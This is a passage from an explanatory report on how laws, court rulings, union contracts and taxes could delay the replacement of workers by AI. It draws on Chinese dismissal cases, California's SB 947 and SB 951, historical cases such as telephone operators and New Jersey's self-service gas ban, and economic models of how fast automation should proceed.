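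A Shanghai court upheld the individual dismissal of a data analyst at a retail company after new software had removed much of the analyst's work. The company abolished the position in 2017, and the analyst refused a store management job with the same rank and pay. L&E Global considers Shanghai's approach slightly more lenient than that of other regions. The software was an ordinary business system rather than modern AI, but the same legal test applied.

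The rulings make dismissal more expensive, but not prohibitively so. The offer Zhou rejected was worth about 12.5 months of his old salary. If AI did the job for almost nothing, the company would recover that sum in a little over a year, and even twice that sum in just over two years. A company that expects to use AI for a decade can afford this, although one that is short of cash might wait.

Eli Friedman, a Cornell professor quoted by Michigan Public, thinks the Chinese state lacks the capacity to enforce its labor laws rigorously and has little interest in doing so. The Beijing decision does not settle the law for the whole country, though a lawyer cited by Stephen G. says it will guide arbitration panels in Beijing and may influence others.

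More importantly, these rulings protect only people who already have a job. An employer can wait for staff to leave and then give their work to AI, without paying severance or defending a case. Higher dismissal costs may even discourage employers from hiring for work that AI could soon do. Young people looking for their first job would then bear more of the harm. In China, almost one in six people aged 16 to 24 who wanted work in June 2026 could not find it, at least partly because the economy was sluggish.

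The Chinese government has since asked employers to plan for displacement. On October 23, 2026, the State Council published 18 measures, outlined in Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026). According to Rai's *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (2026), they encourage companies introducing AI on a large scale to create an "unemployment buffer period," giving workers advance notice and help with retraining or finding another job. The measures also call for caution in labor-intensive industries. But they set no general obligations or deadlines for companies, according to Infobae's *China pide cautela al sustituir trabajadores por IA* (2026), and the government is also pushing firms to adopt AI quickly.

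According to Fisher Phillips, employers in the EU may have to consult workers' representatives about mass layoffs caused by automation, and British tribunals may examine whether the employer considered alternatives. Most US employers can dismiss people at will, so the Chinese rulings have no close American equivalent.

### California's rules on dismissal and notice

California's two new employment laws, SB 947 and SB 951, do not forbid employers to replace workers with AI. From July 1, 2027, SB 947, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to decide whom to discipline or fire. If an employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result using other evidence or the data behind it. The employer must also give the worker a written notice, and each violation carries a $500 penalty, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947*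 (2026).

SB 947 does not apply to a manager's decision to replace 200 clerks with AI agents if no automated system was used to make it. The law does apply if the manager then uses software to choose which 200 of 300 clerks to dismiss. This adds some work to each dismissal but does not raise the cost of having AI do the clerks' jobs.

Existing law requires employers to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people within 30 days at a site with at least 75 employees. From January 1, 2027, SB 951 will also require the notice to identify the jobs affected, the functions that will be automated and the type of technology when AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the layoffs (GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026)). The state will publish summaries. These disclosures could embarrass some employers and would give researchers much better data, but SB 951 does not lengthen the notice period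 or create a right to severance.

Earlier drafts of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), would have required 90 days' notice, applied to layoffs of as few as 25 people, and given displaced workers at larger employers the first chance at other jobs there. Employers would also have had to report when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. Lawmakers removed all of these provisions. Instead, the state must report on AI and hiring by January 2028, and that report may recommend requiring notice of hiring freezes.

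In May, Newsom had also ordered state agencies to study stronger protections, potentially including severance pay and union contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Targets AI Job Displacement in Seeking Agency Proposals* (2026). Requiring severance would raise the one-off cost of replacing each worker, as in China. A tax on automation could add a cost every year, but California's new laws do not include one.

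### What unions have negotiated

Union contracts can protect the number of workers directly. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts, ratified a six-year contract in February 2025 that bars fully automated equipment, so employers cannot save on wages simply by buying cranes that need no operator. They can introduce partly automated machinery only under agreed conditions that protect jobs.

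West Coast ports offer a rough comparison. The dockworkers' union there accepted automation in its 2008 contract, and some terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated. Most have not, which suggests that the cost of buying equipment and rebuilding a working terminal has also held automation back. The East Coast ban has probably slowed automation at some terminals, but it doesn't account for every job that remains there.

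Screenwriters won limits on AI after a five-month strike in 2023. Under their contract, which ran until May 2026, AI couldn't receive a writing credit, and studios couldn't require writers to use it and had to disclose when material they gave a writer came from AI. These terms protected writers' credits and pay on the scripts that studios ordered. A separate clause set a minimum number of writers for many television series. This protected jobs more directly, but it didn't require studios to commission any series.

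Contracts like these cover few people, since only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. They also expire, and members may trade staffing guarantees for higher pay. SB 947 lets unions waive its protections if their contract protects workers from management by algorithm in another way.

### How firms avoid the rules

There is little evidence so far that rules on AI have changed employment. California's new employment laws have not taken effect, and the Chinese rulings are too recent to show up in national figures. The therapy app's withdrawal from Illinois shows that a clear ban can change what companies sell, but softer rules leave employers more ways to comply without keeping workers.

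The easiest way for a firm to avoid rules on dismissal is to stop hiring. If 15% of its staff left every year and it replaced nobody, it would shrink by nearly half in four years without dismissing anyone, so the notice in SB 951 would never apply. If AI helped cause the relative decline in young workers' employment that the Stanford payroll study found, rules on dismissal mainly protect older workers, who have so far been less affected.

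An employer can also avoid giving notice by keeping its layoffs below the threshold. In principle, a large site in California could lay off 49 people every 30 days, or nearly 600 a year, without notifying the state. Disclosure is also weak because the employer judges whether AI was a substantial cause. New York added a question about automation to its layoff notices in March 2025, and hardly any employers answered yes during the first year. Some layoffs that companies blame on AI may have other causes, but a form that employers fill in themselves is unlikely to show which layoffs AI caused.

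Companies can also avoid such rules by using contractors. SB 947 covers only employees, whereas the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered independent contractors (National Law Review, 2026). A company that relies on freelancers can end their assignments without SB 947's human check and, in many countries, without paying severance.

Human review can become a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A review that short satisfies a rule requiring a doctor's signature but preserves almost none of the doctor's work. SB 947 at least requires the reviewer to corroborate the result and the employer to prove that it complied. But the law does not define when an employer "primarily relies"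 on a system, which National Law Review expects to lead to litigation.

Courts can make rules on automated decisions harder to evade. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even when the lender formally makes the final choice. Regulators could go further and set minimum review times or limit how many cases one person may approve in a day. Such limits would preserve more work but also make people spend time on checks that may no longer find anything.

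Finally, firms can move work to places with looser rules. A company can send its bookkeeping or customer service to a contractor abroad, which can then use AI instead of people. This is much harder with work that has to happen in a particular place, such as teaching a class or unloading a ship. Moving work abroad also doesn't avoid a requirement that a licensed person sign the result. A California court, for example, can refuse a filing unless a lawyer signs it, wherever the draft came from. Rules that require a particular person to be present or to take responsibility for each piece of work are therefore harder to avoid than rules on routine office work that nobody needs a license to do.

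### Could Washington override the states?

American states have written most of these rules, so a federal law could remove many of them at once. Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws they considered too burdensome. The order cannot repeal state laws. Congress would have to override them or a court would have to strike them down.

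California has continued to pass laws anyway. Engadget reports that Newsom dismissed the Trump administration's claim that the AI industry can regulate itself, and signed the September laws "in the absence of federal leadership". SB 947 avoids one conflict by exempting automated systems that employers need in order to comply with certain federal laws or contracts on aviation and defense.

The wording of a state rule could determine whether it survives a federal ban on state AI laws. SB 947 explicitly regulates automated systems, which makes it an obvious target. A requirement that teachers be people, or that only licensed professionals practice medicine, doesn't have to mention AI. The ten-year ban proposed in 2025 had an exception for laws that treat AI like comparable technologies. A similar exception might leave in place many licensing rules, which are among the rules that would do most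 to keep people in their jobs.

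## How many years can a rule buy?

How long a rule delays the crossover depends on which cost it raises and how fast the cost of AI is falling. Simple formulas give a rough estimate of the delay for each kind of rule, but they leave out factors that mattered in the history of telephone exchanges, elevators, gas stations, cars and ports.

### Rules that multiply the cost of AI

Suppose AI does a task at a total cost of A, which falls by a factor g each year, while a person does it for H. After t years AI costs A/g^t, and the crossover comes when that equals H. If a rule multiplies the cost of AI by k, the crossover comes when k × A/g^t equals H. Solving both equations for t and subtracting gives the delay in years, where ln is the natural logarithm:

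delay = ln k ÷ ln g

For example, suppose AI costs $400 for a task that a person does for $100, and its cost halves every year (g = 2). The crossover is then two years away. A rule that doubles the cost of AI postpones it by one year, and a rule that multiplies the cost by ten postpones it by 3.3 years. If the cost falls tenfold each year (g = 10), the same rules postpone it by only about four months and one year, respectively.

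The steep falls in AI prices overstate g because they cover only computing. In the *GDPval* scenario, the average total cost of a task fell from $402 with GPT-4o to $307 with GPT-5, which OpenAI released 15 months later. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 1.24 a year. At that rate, a rule that doubled the total cost would delay replacement by more than three years. A tax that doubled only the price of computing would add 76 cents to the $307 and delay replacement by about four days.

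A rule gives workers fewer years if it takes effect after the crossover. In the earlier example of the analyst's report, AI cost $40 and the analyst $100. Doubling the cost of AI to $80 would not return the work to the analyst. Multiplying it by ten, to $400, would make the analyst cheaper again, but only for about two years at g = 2.

### Human review, severance and bans

A human-review requirement adds a cost that doesn't fall, because the reviewer's wage does not depend on the price of AI. If review takes a share s of the original hours, the crossover comes when A/g^t + s × H equals H, and the delay is:

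delay = ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln g

In this formula, g is the yearly fall in all the costs of AI except the review. Both formulas together give these delays:

| Rule | g = 1.25 | g = 2 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the cost of AI | 3.1 years | 1 year | 4 months |
| Multiplies it by ten | 10.3 years | 3.3 years | 1 year |
| Review takes a fifth of the original hours | 1 year | 4 months | 1 month |
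| Review takes half of the original hours | 3.1 years | 1 year | 4 months |
| Review takes all of the original hours | No crossover while the rule stands | No crossover while the rule stands | No crossover while the rule stands |

If review takes a fifth of the original hours, it hardly delays the crossover. But while the rule is in force, AI can replace at most four-fifths of the work, however cheap it becomes. All the workers could keep their jobs only if cheaper services led customers to buy five times as much. If reviewers barely look at each case, as ProPublica reported of Cigna's doctors, review's share of the original hours, s, is close to zero.

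Severance pay causes a similar delay but keeps no work for people once AI replaces them. If a firm expects to use AI for five years, a payment of one year's salary adds a fifth of the wage to each year's cost, which delays replacement by four months at g = 2. The offer that Zhou rejected in Hangzhou was close to that size, at about 12.5 months' pay. Doubling the payment would lengthen the delay to about nine months.

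A ban delays replacement from the date of the crossover until the ban ends, whatever the value of g, so a ban that ends before the crossover has no effect. One that ends five years after the crossover delays replacement by five years, but at g = 2 AI will by then cost 1/32 as much as a person. Firms elsewhere will also have learned how to use it, so replacement could be very fast once the ban ends.

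### What the formulas leave out

The formulas give the date when AI becomes cheaper than workers, but firms often take years to switch after that. This delay can overlap with the delay a rule causes. If a firm needs five years to reorganize and can do so while the rule is in force, postponing the crossover by two years may not keep anyone in work longer.

They also treat H, the cost of a person, as fixed. The economists Cavounidis and Chai studied teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, as trucks came closer to replacing them. Fewer people entered the occupation, and the remaining workers were older. Their wages rose because newcomers wanted extra pay for learning a trade with no future. Higher wages raise H, which brings the crossover forward.

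Dismissal costs discourage hiring, so they can even make some job losses happen sooner. Huetsch argues that where unions make layoffs expensive, firms start shrinking their workforce before they automate.

Finally, a rule can change g. Closing a large market to a technology gives companies less reason to improve it. A review requirement might have the opposite effect by encouraging developers to build tools that make checking faster.

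### Telephone operators

No rule protected the workers in the best-measured case of slow automation. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied how AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, replaced the operators who connected calls by hand. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, but AT&T didn't introduce its first dial telephones until 1919, and it converted its last manual exchange in 1978.

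The first 30 years were spent mostly on improving the switch and adapting it to the telephone business. AT&T's early trials showed no real savings. The company had also designed its handsets, directories and billing around operators, who timed calls and wrote the billing tickets. Callers in large cities asked for an exchange by name, so AT&T had to put letters on the dial before they could place their own calls.

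Over the next 60 years, how soon a city switched to machines depended more on the size of its local market. A network with Q subscribers has Q × (Q − 1) ÷ 2 possible connections, or about a billion for 45,000 subscribers but only two million for 2,000. Operators' work therefore became much more complicated in big cities, where machines saved the most. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least begun to switch, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500.

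Regulation probably explains little of AT&T's delay in automating. The company needed approval to change its prices, but regulators let it charge more when it invested in equipment, which gave it a reason to automate. The state-owned telephone services in Britain and Australia took decades to automate, from 1912 to 1976 and from 1912 to 1991 respectively. Feigenbaum and Gross could not tell whether competition would have made AT&T faster.

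Many operators stayed even after a city switched to machines. AT&T's engineers had expected the machines to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80%, but in small and medium-sized cities the number fell by nearly 50%, because people still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls. A large share of the work can therefore survive for decades even if no rule requires human review.

### Elevator operators

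Elevator operators kept their jobs for about 25 years after the first practical replacement, then lost them quickly. In 1925 engineers at Otis, the elevator maker, completed a system that let passengers run an elevator themselves and collected several passengers on one trip. Gray's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* cites an Otis estimate that two elevators running day and night needed four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year. The new system suited apartment houses, but busy buildings generally kept their operators, partly because passengers still had to open and close the doors.

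An Otis engineer quoted by The Health Care Blog dates automatic elevator doors to 1948 and the first operatorless installation, in a Dallas office building, to 1950. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, the number of elevator operators grew from 41,000 in 1920 to 97,000 in 1950. It then fell to 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970.

By then automatic elevators were clearly cheaper overall. Time's *Goods & Services* reported that an automatic system for busy offices cost only 2.5% more to install than elevators with operators. The Empire State Building expected to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators and recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators, according to Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). That implies savings of at least $6,000 a year per operator.

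Passengers' fears caused part of the delay. Gizmodo describes people walking into an elevator with no operator and straight out again, and treats a 1945 strike by New York's operators as the turning point. The strike gave building owners a new reason to automate by keeping 1.5 million office workers from their jobs, but it cannot have been enough by itself, since automatic doors came three years later and there were still more operators in 1950 than in 1940.

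In 1953 the operators' union in Chicago tried to use the same fears, telling tenants that operators prevented assaults and robberies (Pessimists Archive's *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators*, 1953). This did not save the occupation. Two years later the industry's safety code added a design requirement to deal with overcrowding in automatic elevators, instead of requiring an operator (ASME's *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights*). A few New York apartment buildings have kept operators by choice.

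### Gas stations in New Jersey and Oregon

Bans on self-service gas show how long a rule can last. In the late 1940s Irving Reingold opened a self-service station in Hackensack, New Jersey, and charged less than his competitors. They asked the legislature for a ban, citing safety and jobs, and got one in 1949. Oregon followed in 1951. By the late 1960s nearly half the states had similar laws, according to The Conversation's *Why Jersey girls and guys still don't pump their own gas*.

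These bans made little difference at first. *Customer-Employee Substitution* (Basker, Foster and Klimek, 2017) cites an estimate that only 1% of US stations offered self-service in 1969. Since about half the states allowed it, the share in those states can't have been much above 2%. Self-service then spread quickly, helped by the oil shocks of the 1970s, which made drivers keener to save money. By 1997, 80% of stations offered it. Most states with bans repealed them as pumps became safer and drivers could pay by card.

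Bans on self-service pumps worked where they remained. Basker and colleagues found that between 1977 and 1992, self-service pumps made up less than 5% of pumps in places with a ban and about 70% elsewhere. If self-service would otherwise have taken over by the early 1980s, Oregon's ban delayed it by about 35 years in rural counties, where the ban ended in 2018, and by about 40 years in the rest of the state, where it ended in 2023. New Jersey's ban has delayed it by about 45 years so far.

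The number of jobs saved is less certain. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) puts the number of attendants in New Jersey at about 7,000 and predicts that they will lose their jobs if the ban ends. But Basker and colleagues estimate that self-service stations employed only about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than full-service stations, since somebody still had to take the money. Payment at the pump has probably made the difference larger since. Self-service also shifted the work to drivers, not machines, so a ban on it is only a partial guide to a ban on machines.

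### Britain's Locomotive Acts

Britain restricted motor vehicles before anyone had built a practical car. An act of 1861 required a crew of two and limited speeds to 10 miles per hour, or 5 in towns. The Locomotive Act of 1865 added a person walking at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag and cut the limits to 4 miles per hour, or 2 in towns, according to Solicitors Journal's *Hold your horses*. Railways and the operators of horse-drawn carriages had lobbied for the 1865 act. It raised the vehicles' cost and removed their main advantage by limiting them to walking pace.

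Estimates of the delay vary widely. *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* (2015) quotes a writer who thought the act had stopped innovation in powered road transport for more than 25 years. *The growth of motor traffic*, part of the official study *Traffic in Towns*, describes a delay of only a few years, because the first car did not reach Britain until 1888 and Parliament lifted the restrictions in 1896. The law can therefore have delayed cars by eight years at most. The longer estimate is more plausible for steam carriages, which already existed, and British engineers may have invented less because they had no home market.

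Many members of Parliament had come to think the law was stifling motoring, and other countries were more permissive. The new act raised the speed limit to 14 miles per hour, and by 1914 Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles. This fits the prediction that adoption catches up quickly after a ban ends, although cars also improved greatly in those 18 years.

### Ports

Dockworkers have relied on contracts rather than laws. *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (Freeman, 2021) describes how the unions of New York's longshoremen and printers in the 1950s and 1960s had some success in protecting members' jobs but less in preserving jobs for later generations. Nationally, the number of longshoremen fell by 23% between 1960 and 1970, while that of elevator operators fell by 52%.

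The unions don't explain the whole difference. Replacing longshoremen with cranes also required new ships, containers and ports, as Feigenbaum and Gross note. Such costs also make it hard to measure the effect of today's ban at East and Gulf Coast ports, since most West Coast terminals have not automated even without a ban. Where automation would already be profitable, the ban can delay it until the contract expires in 2030.

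### Why some rules last

New Jersey's ban on self-service gas has survived partly because a station can't move its pumps to another state without losing its local customers. The ban is also easy to enforce, because a regulator can see who is holding the pump. Attendants stop drivers who try to fill their own tanks, and the state can fine a station $50 to $250 for a first offense and $500 for each later one. A rule requiring doctors to read files carefully would be harder to enforce, because a regulator can't easily tell how carefully a doctor has read one.

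The cost to each driver is small. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the economist Vitor Melo compared prices in Oregon's rural counties, which allowed self-service from 2018, with prices in counties that still banned it. Allowing self-service cut the price by 4.4 cents a gallon, or about $29 a year for an average driver. Melo expects a larger saving in New Jersey because wages are higher there. A former head of the state's gas station association estimated the saving at 15 cents or more a gallon, or about $100 a year.

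An attendant, by contrast, stands to lose a whole job. Someone who works full time for $16 an hour earns about $33,000 a year, which is more than 1,100 drivers would save together at $29 each. Many residents also like staying in the car and see the ban as part of the state's identity. Most countries in an informal list of bans in ITIF's *Self-Service Gas as an International Development Indicator?* (2019) are developing countries, including Mexico, India and Brazil, where low wages make such a rule cheaper to keep.

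These features don't guarantee that a rule will last, since Oregon's ban had most of them and still ended. The Locomotive Acts suggest that the burden a rule imposes matters a great deal. They were easy to enforce, applied to journeys that could not move abroad, and benefited two organized industries. But they made cars almost useless, and Parliament removed the restrictions within eight years of the first car's arrival.

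California's requirement for human teachers resembles the New Jersey ban in most respects. Schools are local, teachers have strong unions, and anyone can see whether a person is in charge of a class. But the teacher requirement could cost much more. An attendant's wage adds a few cents to a gallon of gas, whereas teachers' pay is a large part of a school's costs. If AI could teach as well for much less, taxpayers would have more and more reason to want the rule repealed, unless parents valued a human teacher for other reasons. A rule that a lawyer must verify a court filing costs clients less and may last longer, but it also keeps much less of the work for people.

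## Would a slower change be better for workers?

A rule that preserves jobs for ten years helps the people who hold them, but customers usually pay for it through higher prices. Whether workers as a whole gain depends on what happens to those who eventually lose their jobs, and whether a slower change helps them cope. In several economic models, firms left to themselves automate too fast, though the reason differs between models. Many of the numbers in these models are assumed, so they are more useful for identifying the conditions under which a slowdown would help than for deciding how long it should last.

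### The retraining queue

*Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) compares economies that eventually automate the same share of jobs, but at different speeds. Displaced workers join a queue to retrain. Each year some find new work and others permanently give up on working. More people give up when workers join the queue faster than it moves, and when wages in the remaining jobs fall.

Suppose a town has 1,000 workers and AI will eventually take over 350 of their jobs. In the slow version of the model, job losses peak after 20 years at about 13 a year. In the fast version, they peak after three years at about 88 a year. In both versions, a fifth of those waiting for new work find it each year.

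If the queue is short, perhaps 5% of the people in it give up each year. For every 20 who find work, five give up, so a fifth of the displaced workers, or 70 people, never work again. If the queue is crowded and wages are falling, perhaps 15% give up each year. For every 20 who find work, 15 give up, and 150 people never work again. In general:

share who leave for good = exit rate ÷ (retraining rate + exit rate)

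The exit rates of 5% and 15% are simplifications, because the rate changes from year to year in the full model. But they come close to the model's results, in which 93.2% of people remain in the labor force after slow automation and 85.3% after fast automation.

The formula does not include the speed of automation. If people gave up looking for work at the same rate however crowded the queue for jobs was, no more of them would give up under fast automation than under slow automation. How much speed matters therefore depends on how strongly crowding and low wages discourage people. Levy Yeyati points to US areas that competed with Chinese imports, where many people left the labor force permanently, but nobody has measured the effect for AI.

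The slowest path isn't the best one, because it also postpones the gains in output. In the model, firms take about 12 years at the best speed to go from 10% to 90% of the possible automation, compared with about five years at the speed Levy Yeyati uses to illustrate an unregulated market. Even at the best speed, almost 11% of people leave the labor force permanently.

The five-year figure is only an illustration. Levy Yeyati's estimates of actual adoption, based on surveys of firms' use of AI, imply 7 to 15 years, a range that includes the best pace in the model. By the model's numbers, firms may not be moving too fast at present. The model also leaves out that higher output can raise wages during the transition, and Levy Yeyati acknowledges that this omission overstates the case for slowing down.

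Wage statistics could hide the harm. In the model, the remaining workers eventually earn higher wages under fast automation than under slow automation, because fewer people compete with them.

### Other reasons firms might move too fast

When people lose their jobs, their income falls and later partly recovers. Few lenders will lend to them against a job they have not found yet, so they are often short of money in the meantime. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that firms therefore automate too fast. A firm weighs present against future profits at the market interest rate, whereas a displaced worker who cannot borrow needs a dollar now much more than a dollar in ten years. Slowing automation reduces later output but keeps these workers' wages higher in the years when they are short of money.

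In Beraja and Zorzi's simulation of the US economy, the best policy lengthens the half-life of automation, the time until half of it is complete, from 16 years to 22. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%. Their 2022 draft of the paper estimated an overall gain of 4%, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on how they build the model.

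In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider a technology that might do serious harm, such as causing mass unemployment. If the harm appears, some industries won't be able to go back to their old methods. Each year without the harm makes it seem less likely. An industry should adopt the technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance that the harm appears that year, times the chance that the industry can't go back, times the damage from being stuck with the technology. Industries where the harm would be small should therefore adopt it first, and adoption should speed up as confidence grows.

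Surprisingly, they find that a faster-improving technology can justify slower adoption. They assume that the potential harm grows with the technology's power and, in the main case, exceeds its benefits. Faster improvement would therefore make a disaster worse, while a short delay gives up little compared with the benefits still to come.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. Suppose a firm pays a worker $100 for work that AI can do for $30. If the firm automates the work, it saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income from a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales. If the industry has 100 equal firms, the one that automates bears only 35 cents of that loss.

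Each further task is harder to automate, so a firm stops when the cost of the extra difficulty equals the saving. A firm that ignores the lost sales stops when that cost reaches $70. Firms that counted the lost sales would stop at $35, so in this example they automate twice as much as would maximize their combined profits. Knowing this does not help them, because a firm that holds back alone gives up the saving and still loses sales when its competitors lay off workers. A monopolist would stop at $35 because it would bear the whole loss.

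This model is about how much firms automate, but it is also relevant to speed, because the loss is greatest before displaced workers find other income. The basic version exaggerates the loss by assuming that owners spend none of their extra profits in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that relaxing this assumption does not eliminate the problem. The model also leaves out the central bank, which could cut interest rates to support spending.

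In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) considers what could happen if AI displaces workers much faster than new kinds of work appear. Falling sales could push firms to cut costs by automating even more. Chen presents this as a stress test, not a forecast.

### How to tax automation

If firms ignore a cost that their decisions impose on others, economists usually suggest a tax equal to that cost. A government could tax automation at several points:

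| Tax | How a government could collect it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On investment in automation | A charge on the equipment or software, or a smaller tax deduction for buying it | Deciding which purchases replace workers |
| On each automated task or job | Employers report the work that AI has taken over | Employers can underreport, or simply stop hiring |
| On tokens | A percentage added to the customer's AI bill | Checking token counts, and reaching firms that run their own models |
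| On FLOP | A charge on the operations a data center performs | It can discourage research as well as use |

Some governments have tried or considered measures like these. Beraja and Zorzi note that South Korea reduced its tax credits for automation, Nevada imposed a tax on autonomous vehicles, and Geneva's legislature proposed a tax on automated cashiers. The US tax system, by contrast, favors automation.

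A token tax would probably be the easiest to collect. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes how it might work. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would owe ten cents on every dollar of tokens it sold. The cloud company running the model would check the token count from outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the AI company's systems. The money would go to the country where people use the AI, so countries without AI companies would also get some.

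This tax would hardly slow the replacement of workers, though. Irwin and colleagues would charge only final consumers and exempt businesses that use AI to produce something else, such as a firm that replaces its accountants with AI. Even if the tax covered such firms, it would add less than eight cents to GPT-5's cost for an average task in *GDPval*. A token tax can raise money, but a government that wants to keep people in work would need to tax something else.

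A tax on automated tasks would be much heavier. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would set it equal to the lost sales that each firm ignores, about $35 for every $100 of wages replaced in the example above. For the analyst's report described earlier, AI saves an hour and a half of work, or $75, so the tax would be about $26. Producing the report with AI would then cost $66 instead of $40. That is still well below the analyst's $100, so even this tax would save jobs only where AI's advantage is small.

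They argue that neither a universal basic income nor a tax on profits would solve the problem. A basic income gives people more to spend but doesn't change how much a firm saves from each layoff. A profit tax takes a share of the firm's profit, whatever its size, so the most profitable level of automation is the same with or without the tax.

### Temporary or permanent?

In Beraja and Zorzi's simulation, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls close to zero by year 25. By then most of the displaced workers have found other work or retired, and younger people have chosen other occupations. Keeping the tax after that would reduce output without helping anyone through a difficult period.

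A tax this low might do little to slow AI. If it raised the total cost of using AI by 7%, the formula in the previous section gives a delay of less than four months, even if that cost fell by only 20% a year. Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to changes in US wages since 1980, so the extra six years in their simulation may not apply to AI.

The tax on automated tasks could also shrink over time. If retraining funded by the tax helped displaced workers recover 60% of their lost income instead of 30%, the tax in the example would fall from $35 to $20.

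Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about timing in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*. In their model, AI at first narrows the pay gap between office and manual workers. This makes it easier to share income without discouraging anyone from working, so the government should subsidize AI. It should start taxing AI only when office workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs.

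A permanent tax makes more sense if the purpose is to share income rather than to ease a transition. In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, Atolia and colleagues find that workers would vote to tax capital more than labor in the long run to pay for a partial basic income. A government should therefore decide the purpose of an automation tax before introducing it, because otherwise nobody will know when to end the tax.

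### The case against delay

Governments may be able to learn what AI does to workers only by letting people use it, in which case they would learn nothing by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies to Acemoglu and Lensman, who assume that the risks become clearer over time whether or not anyone adopts the technology.

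Suppose AI brings benefits of $1 billion a year but has a 40% chance of doing $3 billion of damage a year. Using it for one year loses $200 million on average. But the government also learns during that year whether AI is harmful, and can stop its use if it is. AI has a 60% chance of turning out to be safe and producing another $1 billion the next year. If next year's money is worth 90% as much as this year's, that chance is worth $540 million now, more than enough to make up for the expected loss in the first year.

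This argument assumes that adoption can be reversed. If it can't, Gans finds that starting on a limited scale can be best, which is close to Acemoglu and Lensman's advice. Nobody can fully observe the loss of jobs without using AI, and the loss is partly irreversible because some people who leave the labor force won't return. That favors trials in a few places or occupations, like Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, over a general ban or unrestricted use.

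Delay also reduces output. If AI eventually raised US output by 5%, postponing that gain by one year would cost about $1.6 trillion. If AI also displaced a tenth of the country's roughly 160 million workers, that would be about $100,000 per displaced worker. The 5% is an assumption, and the tenth is Acemoglu's estimate of likely job displacement within a decade, as reported in *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026). Acemoglu is generally skeptical about how much AI will raise productivity, however, and if the gain in output were 0.5%, a year's delay would cost only $10,000 per displaced worker.

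In medicine, delay can harm people's health. Requiring a doctor to approve every routine prescription renewal preserves work for doctors, but patients who can't get an appointment may go without their medicine. On a Cato Institute podcast, the economist John Cochrane gives two examples of harm from resisting other technologies: opposition to genetically modified crops kept vitamin-enriched rice from children in poor countries, and opposition to nuclear power made electricity expensive.

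Cochrane also warns that rules against new technology mostly protect whoever is already in business. Taxi companies tried to keep Uber out, and now there is pressure to restrict Waymo's driverless cars to protect Uber's drivers. New Jersey's ban on self-service gas began in much the same way.

These drawbacks are a stronger reason to avoid a blanket delay than a selective one. A government could let AI into medicine quickly and slow it where the benefit to customers is small and displaced workers have few alternatives. Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports rules that differ by industry. But every industry will lobby whoever decides which ones go slowly, and the industries with strong lobbies may not be the ones whose workers most need time.

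### Would it be better to share the gains?

If AI makes the economy richer, a government could let it spread and compensate those who lose out. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into those AI can replace, those who build it, and everyone else. As AI improves, the wages of replaceable workers fall, the wages of people who build AI rise faster than the economy grows, and everyone else's wages rise in line with the economy. The government can leave every group better off without slowing AI by taxing the people who build it and paying the people it replaces.

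If the goal is only for replaceable workers to keep their old standard of living, the tax rate first rises and then falls, because other workers become so rich that a small share of their wages is enough. If the goal is for everyone to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising. Jackson and Kanik also find that a monopoly in AI would slow its adoption and reduce inequality, but leave less to share.

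Their result rests on two generous assumptions. The first is that people work just as much however heavily the government taxes them, so the taxes don't reduce output. The second is that workers replaced by AI move straight into other jobs at lower pay, with no unemployment and nobody giving up on work. This leaves out the problems that make speed matter in the models of Levy Yeyati and of Beraja and Zorzi.

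Beraja and Zorzi agree that compensation would be better if governments could provide enough of it. They calculate that governments would have to pay each displaced worker about $20,000 to match the benefit workers get from the automation tax. For a million workers, that is $20 billion, which is less than 3% of what the four largest hyperscalers planned to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026, but far more than the United States has budgeted for its program for workers displaced by trade.

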